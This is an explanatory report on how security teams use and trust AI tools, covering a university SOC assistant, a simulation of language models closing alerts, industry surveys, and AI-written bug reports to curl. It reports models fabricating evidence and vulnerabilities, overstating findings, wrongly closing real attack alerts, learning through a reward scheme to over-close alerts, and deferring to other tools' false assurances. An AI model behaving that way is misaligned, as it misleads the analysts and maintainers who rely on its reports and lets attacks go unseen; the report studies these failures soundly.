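If analysts must reach their own verdict before they see an AI's, the AI saves them little time. A designer can instead let the AI investigate and make its evidence quick to check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at this in the security operations center (SOC) of a large university. Analysts there hardly used the AI assistant when it gave them correct findings as text. After the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, use grew until nearly half of the SOC's tickets went through it.

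Two doctoral students spent 14 months in the SOC as entry-level analysts, working regular shifts with colleagues who were mostly students too. They noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying addresses between browser tabs and waiting for results, and only a small part of it judging whether an attack was real. They built the assistant to gather the evidence and draft the report, and left the judgement to the analyst.

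The assistant is a language model that can call a fixed set of lookups, choosing each one based on earlier results. It runs on a computer inside the SOC, so internal addresses and people's names never leave the network. Because all the lookups are read-only, an investigation that goes wrong wastes time but cannot close a ticket, block an address or disable an account.

For the last four months, the researchers offered the assistant to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, because these analysts were less likely to miss its mistakes. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets between 29 April and 31 July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. For each ticket, the researchers compared the assistant's draft with the report the analyst filed.

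### One ticket from alert to report

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026), in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe a real ticket that they gave to an earlier version of the assistant. In November 2025, an alert reported that a university address had contacted an outside server. The traffic matched the signature of a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote access. The assistant took six steps:

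1. It searched the network logs for traffic between the two addresses and found the connection.
2. It looked up the server on VirusTotal, a website that collects verdicts from many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the server's domain name and none flagged its numerical address.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the internal address behind the one in the alert.
4. It checked which device had been using that internal address at the time.
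5. It looked up the device's owner in the university's directory.
6. It wrote a report that called the computer "likely compromised" and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

The report also called the domain a "confirmed" control server for the backdoor, which is a strong claim given that 78 of 95 scanners did not flag it. An analyst looking at the VirusTotal page can judge this independently.

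On another ticket, the assistant's first verdict was wrong. The alert was for a possible SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in a web request. The assistant called the request malicious because of the alert's label and the sender's bad reputation, and recommended isolating the machine. When the researcher handling the ticket told it to examine the traffic, it found a request for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name and changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

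The two researchers worked eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant. Their published times total 36% less with the assistant. They already knew each case the second time, so the saving was 56% on the four tickets they did by hand first but only 4% on the four they did with the assistant first. The later study, which had no timed comparison, puts the time saving for the three main users at 30 to 50%, based largely on their own estimates of how long tickets take by hand.

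### Why analysts wanted screenshots

The first version analysts received reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. Their caution made sense because a language model can write that 17 scanners flagged a domain even if no lookup returned that result, and a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether one did.

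On 28 May, the researchers added software that opened the page behind each lookup in a browser and attached a screenshot to the draft. The model could produce only text, so it could not have fabricated the screenshot. Its investigations stayed the same, but analysts could now confirm a finding at a glance. This gave them a reason to rely on a particular finding without knowing how often the model made things up.

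The researchers used a text-similarity score, which they call draft reuse, to measure how much of each draft remained in the final report. A report that an analyst writes from scratch still scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and device names as the draft. Median reuse was 50% on the three tickets before the change and 96.7% on the 105 tickets after it.

Three tickets are far too few to show that the screenshots caused the difference. Two of the three drafts scored no higher than a rewritten report would, and the analyst kept the third almost whole. If one more analyst had kept a draft, the "before" median would have been about as high as the "after" median. Chance could easily produce this result. Of all 108 tickets, 59 had a reuse score of at least 95%, so three tickets picked at random would include at most one of them about 43% of the time. Banstola and colleagues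 therefore treat the comparison as descriptive.

Usage is better evidence. Analysts brought three tickets to the assistant in the four weeks before the change and 105 in the nine weeks after it. The researchers, who worked in the same SOC, also saw attitudes shift at that point. But analysts were getting used to the tool over the same period, and the researchers made other changes to it.

Convenience may also explain part of the increase. Analysts at this SOC already attached screenshots to their own reports. When the assistant supplied only text, they still had to open every page to take the screenshots, so the assistant saved them little work. They kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of the later tickets, perhaps to verify the findings, to complete the report, or both.

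A genuine screenshot can still support a wrong conclusion. On one ticket, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their internet address. Some malware uses such sites, and the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one example as background. The assistant looked up that malware and reported it as if it were on the computer. Nothing connected the two, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. On another ticket, a screenshot of a search with no results helped the analyst spot a mistake and point out that the assistant had searched only one type of log.

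### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts used at least some of the draft's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%). They agreed with its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). The paper's counts imply the following breakdown:

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst said benign | Analyst said uncertain | Analyst said malicious | Recommendation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
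| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 20 |

Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts but only 34 of the other 70, a large difference that the overall rates hide. Of the 36 verdicts they changed, they made 34 less severe. The 69% acceptance rate for recommendations is also inflated by benign drafts, which recommend no action and so leave nothing to reject. On the other 70 tickets, analysts kept the recommendation about half the time. They never added an action that the assistant had not proposed.

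Only seven tickets had directly opposite verdicts, with the assistant calling the activity malicious and the analyst calling it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider the malware mix-up a clear error by the assistant and describe the other six as judgement calls. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked the suspicious traffic, and the assistant and the analyst disagreed only about whether to call it malicious.

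On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. They usually kept the rest of the draft, so they seem to have treated an uncertain verdict as a decision left to them. The deletion becomes a problem if the alert later turns out to be part of an attack, because readers of the filed report will see a firm verdict and no sign of the assistant's doubt.

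### A harmless pattern the assistant could not recognise

Fifteen of those 26 tickets came from the same detection rule, which flags Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use tunnels to control machines they have broken into, but students at this university also set them up for ordinary purposes. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no way to look it up, so it kept labelling the alerts uncertain.

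It lacked the local base rate. Suppose that in a year, students' tunnels set off 300 alerts at a university and an attacker's tunnel sets off one. The chance that any given alert is an attack is then 1 in 301, or about 0.3%. At a bank where staff rarely have a reason to open a tunnel, there might be three harmless alerts and one attack, which makes the chance 25%. With the 1% threshold from the first section's cost example, the university should close the alert and the bank should investigate it, even if every lookup gives the same result in both places.

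*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, reports a similar problem. One manager's language model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

A SOC could give the assistant a record of how often each kind of alert has been harmless, but the record has to be based on investigations. If analysts close tunnel alerts because earlier ones were harmless, they will record an attacker's tunnel as harmless too. Shortcuts that analysts give the assistant carry a similar risk. One analyst told it that every address ending in the university's own domain was "not malicious", a rule that would fail if an intruder took over a university server.

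### Letting analysts edit the instructions

Analysts could also change the assistant's system prompt, its standing instructions. These set the order in which it looks things up, when it should drop a line of inquiry and how it lays out the report. They could save several versions and switch between them without asking the researchers. In July, the researchers added a revised standard prompt based on analysts' comments.

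| Prompt in use | Tickets | Median draft reuse | Mean draft reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original standard prompt | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised standard prompt | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Analyst's own prompt | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts became more comfortable trusting the output as they shaped the assistant's behaviour. This is plausible and fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts. But the revised prompt changed only the report's layout, and reuse was still far higher than with the original. Much of the gain may therefore come from laying out drafts the way analysts want. Analysts who wrote a prompt may also have liked the assistant more to begin with.

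Analysts who control the instructions can improve the work as well as the layout, for example by adding a check that the assistant tends to skip. They can also build their own blind spots into every investigation. Draft reuse would rise in both cases, so the SOC would have to compare error rates to tell which had happened.

Analysts rarely corrected the assistant by replying to it. They sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format. On the rest, they usually kept nearly all of the assistant's draft or wrote their own report.

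### Was the high reuse a sign of over-trust?

A sceptic could read the same figures as evidence of over-trust. More than half of the filed reports were almost entirely the assistant's text, and analysts accepted every benign verdict. Towards the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the assistant).

Banstola and colleagues reply that analysts were suspicious of the findings until they could check them, and kept changing verdicts and recommendations afterwards. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the assistant had invented it. The records also show that analysts added their own screenshots on 51 tickets and filled in details that the assistant's lookups had failed to find on 12. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts were using an unofficial tool at their own risk, and that their caution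 might change if management formally approved it.

The reply is convincing for the "uncertain" and "malicious" verdicts, which analysts often overruled. It is much weaker for the "benign" verdicts, where over-trust would do the most harm. Nobody independently checked the assistant's accuracy, so if it had wrongly cleared two real attacks and the analysts had agreed, the table would look the same. In Bono's phishing experiment, 46% of analysts who saw a wrong "safe" verdict missed the attack. The university analysts may have done better because they had screenshots to examine, but the study cannot show this.

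The researchers suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. Redoing the 38 that the assistant judged benign would take less than ten hours at 15 minutes each. Even if the reviewers found no missed attacks, so small a sample could only show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 8% of the assistant's benign verdicts were wrong. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant, so the result might not apply to the rest of the queue.

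### How other security teams use language models

Elsewhere, analysts also seem to prefer tasks whose results they can check. Singh and colleagues analysed the largest record of use, 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC sent to GPT-4 over ten months. Ndichu and colleagues report that 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing commands and 22% were about writing and editing text. Analysts mostly used the model to make sense of technical data and made the decisions themselves. About 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations, so many analysts consulted it only when they needed something specific.

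*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work. Among posts that described adopted uses, 28% mentioned scripts and database queries, 26% mentioned reports, and 18% mentioned triage and incident response. An analyst can test a script by running it but may never find out that a triage verdict was wrong. Only five posts described handing whole classes of tasks to a fully autonomous system.

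In those posts, 55 of the 58 opinions on reliability were negative, yet 200 of the 373 posts that discussed adoption reported active use. The complaints and the reports of use often came from different people, and people are more likely to post about a tool's reliability when it has failed. Still, based on these figures, widespread use of these tools seems to be poor evidence of trust in them.

Checking can use up the time that a tool saves. One Reddit poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its AI system as dealing with incidents. In a survey covered in ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools*, nearly half of security professionals said AI had reduced workplace stress, but 32% said AI had increased it. The more stressed respondents were more likely to spend a long time deciding when to trust AI output.

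In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) measured this burden at Google. They asked 18 security analysts to work with summaries of 50 real incidents. When a model wrote the summaries alone, analysts found factual errors in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, dates from 2024, so current error rates are probably lower. Analysts then edited some of the drafts, and two other analysts preferred the edited versions to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons.

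The editors corrected facts in 59% of the drafts, so they were clearly checking them. But they had to compare each draft with the full record of the incident. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. The two judges compared overall quality, so the 77% does not show how many errors the editors left in. One analyst also valued writing summaries as a chance to confirm that the investigation had answered all its original questions, and a ready-made draft can remove that check even when everything in it is true.

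*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a result similar to the university's. Two researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC and built AI tools with its analysts, who went from scepticism to sustained use. This suggests that the approach can work in a company, though the evidence is not fully independent because two of the paper's authors also worked on the university study.

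The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried more about what happens after people come to trust a tool. In almost all the interviews, they rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks, above invented information. One manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip it "again and again" without noticing that the model was now making the decisions. A few interviewees admitted they did not always verify a model's output.

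Many wanted models to show their reasoning and sources, although some warned that the sources are not always reliable and that reasoning can look sound even when the answer is wrong. Screenshots taken by separate software help analysts catch invented sources, but only if they look at them. A majority also wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The university's assistant did lean that way, and its analysts regularly removed its warnings. They were probably right about the tunnels, but an analyst who deletes such warnings every week may also delete one about a real threat.

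A SOC could test whether its analysts still check the evidence by occasionally giving them a practice ticket in which the draft's text contradicts the attached screenshot. If fewer of them notice the contradiction over the months, they have come to rely on the assistant's track record instead of its evidence.

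## Letting a language model close alerts: a test in a simulated company

The university's assistant could investigate tickets but not close them. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) let language models close alerts in a simulated company where the researcher knew every attack in advance. The models removed about 90% of the false positives they saw, but they also closed so many genuine alerts that 31 to 44% of the attacks they were shown disappeared from the analysts' queue. After Canale restricted which alerts a model could close and improved the alerts themselves, far fewer attacks disappeared.

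### From 422,509 events to 85 alerts

The simulated company has 200 employees, and Canale modelled its computer systems on those Google has publicly described using. A program generates the company's activity and records it in 35 kinds of log. Canale added 26 types of attack to this activity. In one, an account logs in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later. The program also generates harmless events that look suspicious, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage.

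On an average day in the main experiment, the logs recorded 422,509 events. Detection rules and statistical profiles of normal behaviour reduced these to 4,732 signals, which another program combined into 85 alerts. A language model processed only these alerts, because it needed one to six seconds for each and would have been far too slow for the raw events.

The combining program keeps a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, device or service. A new signal gets the weight

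w = s / (1 + f/10)

where s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times a day its rule fires. The signal then raises the risk from r to

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Suppose a rule with a score of 0.8 fires ten times a day, which gives it a weight of 0.4. If a second rule with a weight of 0.5 fires for the same person, that person's risk reaches 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, enough for an alert. A rule with the same score of 0.8 that fires 100 times a day has a weight of only 0.07. Without new signals, the risk halves every six hours.

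For each alert, the model receives the risk score, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as a person's job, usual working hours and whether they are on call. It returns a verdict of "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", a stated confidence, and a list of the events it relied on. In the first test, a "benign" verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

Canale compares detection methods by the share of attacks they find with at most ten false positives a day, a limit that represents the analysts' time. Simple rules that match single events against known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. Within the limit, they found none, while the combining program found 49%. This measure somewhat overstates every method's performance, because Canale picks the cut-off after seeing which alerts were real. With cut-offs fixed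 in advance, the better methods found nearly as many attacks but exceeded ten false positives a day in two to four of seven test runs.

### False positives removed and attacks lost

The first test ran for a day and a half and included 73 attacks. Before any model processed the alerts, they covered 39 of those attacks. Canale tried two of Google's models, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 4.

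| | Attacks that reached analysts | Detected attacks lost | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 39 of 73 | – | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 of 73 | 17 of 39 (44%) | 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 of 73 | 12 of 39 (31%) | 3.3 |

An attack counts as lost only if no alert about it is left. Every event the models cited was in the data they had received, so they did not invent evidence. They drew wrong conclusions from real events, and the university's screenshots could not have prevented that error. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide. Flash-Lite's confidence had a Brier score of 0.25, the score a model would get by answering 50% every time.

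Gemini 4 removed about 44 false positives over the test and lost 12 attacks, or roughly four false positives for each attack. That isn't worth it if a missed attack costs more than four needless investigations. But the simulated company has about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. If attacks were 100 times rarer and nothing else changed, the model would remove about 370 false positives for each attack it lost, which would be worth it at the first section's cost ratio of 99. The share of attacks lost is therefore more useful for judging the model's quality than for deciding whether a company should use it.

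The comparison is also slightly biased against the models, because Canale counts every attack that reaches an analyst as kept, even though analysts miss attacks too, as some of Bono's control group did.

### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's recommended system handles signals and alerts in a fixed order:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program reading passwords it has no reason to read, go straight to analysts.
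2. The combining program processes the other signals. It now also passes part of each signal's weight to linked identities, for example from a laptop to its owner.
3. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go to analysts, and the model never sees them.
4. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts. It can close one only with a "benign" verdict and a stated confidence of at least 0.9.
5. Every alert that the model does not close goes to analysts.

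Over three simulated two-day periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks (61%). Of those, 102 reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The other 25 depended on the model's verdicts, and it lost none of them. It cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The model's judgement had improved only a little. It still closed 109 of the 395 alerts in which it could see part of an attack (28%), compared with 21 of 59 (36%) in the first test. Analysts still received at least one other alert for each attack. Passing risk between linked identities creates these extra alerts, which also take time to read. Analysts received 124 alerts a day, down from 162 without the model.

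The paper's own breakdown suggests that the better alerts did more than the policy to make the model usable, although Canale gives the policy most of the credit. With those alerts and no restrictions, Gemini 4 lost only four of the 127 attacks and left 3.3 false positives a day. Adding the restrictions prevented those four losses but left 2.5 more false positives a day.

The restrictions also limit how many attacks a model can lose, however good or bad it is. In these runs, a model that closed every alert it saw could have lost at most 25 of the 127 detected attacks. Canale tested this limit by replacing Gemini 4 with a small model trained on labelled alerts. The small model lost 15 of those 25 attacks, and the other 102 still reached people.

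The small model always passed the confidence check because every training example had a confidence of 0.9, so it output 0.9 every time. Canale suggests calculating confidence separately from the model's written answer and calibrating it on alerts not used in training, but did not test this.

Training can also teach a model to close too many alerts. Canale gave another version of the small model points for its verdicts: 1 for closing a false positive, 0 for sending one to review, −1 for closing an attack and 0.5 for sending an attack to review. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and reviewing it earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more points whenever p is below 40%, whereas the threshold in the first section's cost example was 1%.

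Six training runs started from the same model, which wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar attacks. That share rose in every run, to between 43% and 86%. The point system used in training may explain the increase, but the evidence is mixed. Making the penalty for closing an attack alert five times larger reduced these wrong closures in one run and slightly increased them in another.

### Fresh data and unfamiliar attacks

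Canale generated three more two-day periods after finishing the design. The system kept 57% of the attacks, again at 5.8 false positives a day, but the model lost four of the 23 attacks that depended on it. The earlier result of no losses in 25 was compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. Over all six periods, the model lost four of 48. A buyer should therefore put more weight on tests that use data from after the design was finished, and ask how many attacks the tool had a chance to lose.

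The results for unfamiliar attacks were much worse. Canale had written 16 of the attack types before tuning the detection rules and the other ten afterwards. In the first three periods, the system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the older types (88%) and 14 of 81 attacks of the newer types (17%). The tuned rules caused this failure, not the language model, which cannot judge an attack that raises no alert.

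The overall 61% is therefore an average that depends on the share of attacks that are familiar. If nine in ten were unfamiliar, the same system would find about 24%. Analysts would have good reason to trust it with familiar attacks but very little with new ones. They probably wouldn't discover this difference through daily use, because the attacks it misses leave nothing in the queue.

Some gaps are easy to close once somebody finds them. No method that kept to a realistic number of alerts could detect bulk copying that appeared in only one log. Canale added a check for unusual volumes of data at each hour of the day, which found 29 of 39 such attacks with no extra false positives. Because the check was added to fix a known gap, this result is little evidence of how the system would handle a new attack.

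All these percentages come from one author, who built the simulated company, wrote the attacks and designed the defence. The simulated logs are also ideal, since every system records its activity and every device has a known owner. Canale therefore describes the positive results as best cases. When the list of device owners was missing, one version of the combining program produced 64% more false positives.

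Canale ran several of the detection methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include the activity of a team hired to act as intruders. With up to 100 false positives a day allowed, the methods found that team only once. The records came from a single kind of log, so the methods had little to combine. The simulation is good evidence that an unrestricted model can miss many attacks even under favourable conditions, but its percentages are not forecasts for a real company.

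### Opponents, and tools that trust other tools

Text written by attackers can also mislead a model that triages alerts, so accuracy on ordinary cases does not measure how far the model can be trusted against an opponent. A model that wrongly closes the alerts for 5% of the attacks in a test will catch 95% of future attacks if they resemble those in the test. But an attacker who learns which kinds of attack the model misses can use only those, and the model might then catch almost none of that attacker's attempts.

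Measuring this kind of trustworthiness requires testers who try to defeat the system and adapt when they fail. Their result applies only to opponents with similar skill and number of attempts. Fixed limits on the model's authority are useful because they keep some alerts from reaching it, so it cannot close those alerts even if it is misled.

Adding a second AI tool to check the first may provide less protection than it seems to. When another tool falsely reported that a safety check was present, Liu and Gao's code-auditing models did not look for the error, though they were often able to detect it. One of them, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms in its audits but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

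Printing the contradicting line of code beside a false note did not help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify at first seemed to raise accuracy from 64% to 82%, but on new code the gain was much smaller and not statistically significant. Alibaba's qwen-plus model disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, yet false assurances still lowered its detection rate by 11 percentage points on a later set of functions.

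The same over-trust in a SOC could undo much of the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose one tool wrongly clears 10% of attacks, and a second tool, working independently, would miss 10% of those. Then 1% of attacks would get past both. If the second tool is given the first one's verdict and half the time accepts it without checking, 5.5% would get through. A team can avoid this by hiding the first verdict from the second tool, as it would for a human reviewer.

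### How much authority organisations grant

*Is an AI SOC Safe to Trust?*, an article by the security vendor Secure.com, misdescribes a 14% figure and attributes it to the wrong source. The article claims that a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 14% of security professionals let AI close alerts with nobody involved.

Another vendor, Darktrace, surveyed more than 1,500 people and published the figure in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance carried the same text on its website and labelled a later article about the survey as Darktrace's work. The 14% say AI can independently take some remediation actions, meaning actions against a threat. Another 70% require human approval, 13% let AI only make recommendations, and 2% give it no part in decisions.

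The difference matters because people are more likely to notice a wrong remediation than a wrong closure, since an employee whose laptop stops working will call the help desk. A company might also let AI close alerts while forbidding it to disconnect machines. Microsoft's phishing agent, for example, already closed "safe" emails automatically when Bono tested it. The 14% figure therefore does not show how many organisations let AI close alerts.

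Answers also depend on who is asked and what they are asked. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers reported independent remediation, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how advanced their systems are, although the two groups may work for different kinds of company. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports a survey on software vulnerabilities in which 32% of organisations allowed automated remediation without approval. In another survey, reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates*, 53% trusted AI with narrow actions such as blocking a malicious internet address, but some of them may still require approval.

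In Darktrace's survey, 89% of respondents said they had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, yet 74% were limiting AI's autonomy until its outputs became easier to explain. Explanations can persuade people without helping them spot errors, so the measured rate of wrongly closed alerts would be a better basis for giving AI more authority.

### The arguments for and against more autonomy

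The main argument for letting AI act alone is speed. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* cites the security company CrowdStrike's estimate that criminals take 29 minutes on average to spread beyond the first machine they enter. The fastest took 27 seconds. Darktrace, which sells automated response, says that waiting for approval can recreate the backlog that AI was supposed to clear.

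Canale simulated this choice with the 73 attacks from the first test. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median time of 28.7 minutes and did 76 reviews a day. When the system acted on the model's confident verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, and people did only six reviews a day. People reviewing every alert contained about 16 attacks within 28.7 minutes, nearly as many as the automatic system contained in total. The automatic system contained attacks sooner, which would matter most against the fastest intruders, but it contained 15 fewer.

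The automatic system also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, for example by cutting off an engineer during an outage. In a real company, attacks would be much rarer but outages would not. If attacks were 100 times rarer, the system would act correctly about once a week but still act wrongly twice a day. Canale recommends automatic action only in a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

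Requiring human approval gives an analyst a chance to object when a model is wrong, though analysts often defer to a mistaken "safe" verdict. If the model closes an alert by itself, nobody reviews the decision unless the team checks a sample of closed alerts.

The other argument for autonomy is that many alerts already get no human attention. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated. Dropzone sells AI for this work, so its figure has the same weakness as the earlier vendor surveys. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the uninvestigated share at nearly half in many organisations. According to the SANS Institute's summary of that vendor-sponsored paper, spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts.

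Even a model that makes many mistakes is an improvement for alerts that nobody would otherwise read. If Gemini 4 missed 31% of the attacks in an unread pile, the same share it missed in Canale's first test, it would still bring the other 69% to somebody's attention. This is a good reason to let a model pick alerts from the unread pile for analysts to investigate. A team can do that without also letting the model close alerts that analysts would otherwise have read, which this reasoning does not justify.

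## AI-reported software flaws: the curl project in 2026

AI tools that flag more cases also give people more to check. This happened in 2026 to curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, which has billions of installations. A small team maintains it under its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who has described his experience with AI-written security reports in blog posts, letters and talks. Within about a year, these reports went from often describing invented flaws to being mostly accurate, and the team had more work than before.

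### From invented flaws to real ones

In April 2019, curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a website that passes them to software makers. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine reports. But Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) describes a sharp decline in quality that year. About 20% of submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports, and only about 5% had proved to be real vulnerabilities. In a later talk, Stenberg estimated that slop made up 30 to 70% of submissions and said the exact rate was hard to assess.

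Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one such report, which described a crash and included debugger output as proof. The function named as the cause did not exist, the debugging session was made up, and the crash did not happen.

curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, which Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The team also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By then the invented reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at its level from 2024, before the flood of AI reports.

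| Period | Reports received | Invented reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | About 20% | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | No longer a problem | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | No figure | No figure |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day at the peak | Practically gone | No figure |

Ending the rewards may have driven away people who submitted junk for money. When a reader asked what curl had changed, however, Stenberg, posting as "bagder", said it had changed nothing and attributed the trend to changes in the tools. His informal poll of other projects supports this explanation. Maintainers of more than 25 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, saw the same trend, which curl's decision about its own rewards cannot explain.

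The curl team's work increased even as the share of valid reports rose. When two reports arrived each week and 5% were valid, the team had about 1.9 reports to reject each week and one real flaw to fix every ten weeks. In May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. If 15% of seven weekly reports were valid, the team had about one real flaw to fix each week and six reports to reject, roughly three times as many rejections as before.

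Each rejection probably took longer too. A maintainer can quickly see that a function does not exist, but when a report accurately describes odd behaviour, someone has to work out whether an attacker could use it. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days.

The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. In October the pressure was worse than ever. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 24 October that the team was receiving about ten new reports a day and had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

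### Handling minor flaws in public

Software projects usually keep a reported vulnerability secret until they have released a fix. On 26 October 2026, curl stopped doing this for flaws of low and medium severity, which reporters must now post on its public issue tracker. Only flaws of high or critical severity stay private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the "high" level.

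Stenberg hoped that outsiders would help judge the reports and check the fixes before release. Researchers with AI tools were already searching each published fix for related mistakes, so curl might as well have their help earlier. The policy gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before users can install the fix, but Stenberg accepts this because the flaws do little harm.

The curl project could not ignore minor vulnerabilities. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, a number in a worldwide public catalogue. curl assigns the numbers for its own software, but if it refuses one for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will assign it.

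The policy depends on reporters to sort flaws by severity before they post them. Stenberg considers this safe because reporters almost never understate a problem. If people and tools tend to exaggerate severity, a maintainer has more reason to believe a "low" rating than a "critical" one.

### One scan, judged by different claims

In late October, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that uses the company's AI models to search open-source code for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, the team received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. The reports came with reproducers (small programs or scripts that trigger the reported behaviour), and many included a suggested fix.

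In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged that another 36 reports described ordinary bugs and three described no bug. The last of these recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

Whether this was a good result depends on the claim:

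| Claim | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The code has a real problem here | 41 of 45 | 91% |
| The problem is a vulnerability | 5 of 45 | 11% |
| It is a vulnerability of the stated severity | 4 of 45 | 9% |

The scanner deserves a lot of trust from maintainers when it points to a place in the code, but very little when it calls the problem a vulnerability. Lee and See's idea of specificity, that trust should attach to a particular function, applies here to each claim in a report.

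Maintainers can leave an ordinary bug in the normal queue, but a vulnerability needs a CVE and a security advisory that lists every affected version, and users have to look for an update. A team that trusted the scanner's "vulnerability" label would have done this extra work 40 times unnecessarily. But ignoring the scanner because it was wrong 89% of the time would have left 41 problems in the code.

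How the scanner compares with other reports also depends on whether all real bugs count or only confirmed vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports turned out to be ordinary bugs. If another 15% were confirmed vulnerabilities, as in April, then 58% had found a real problem, compared with 91% of the scanner's reports. For confirmed vulnerabilities alone, the scanner did slightly worse, at 11% against about 15%, but that difference could easily be chance in a batch of 45.

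The 11% also depends on the team's standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The team had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, partly to protect its own time, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. An interim count, taken after the team had assessed only some of the reports, put six in the "low" category, one more than the final five.

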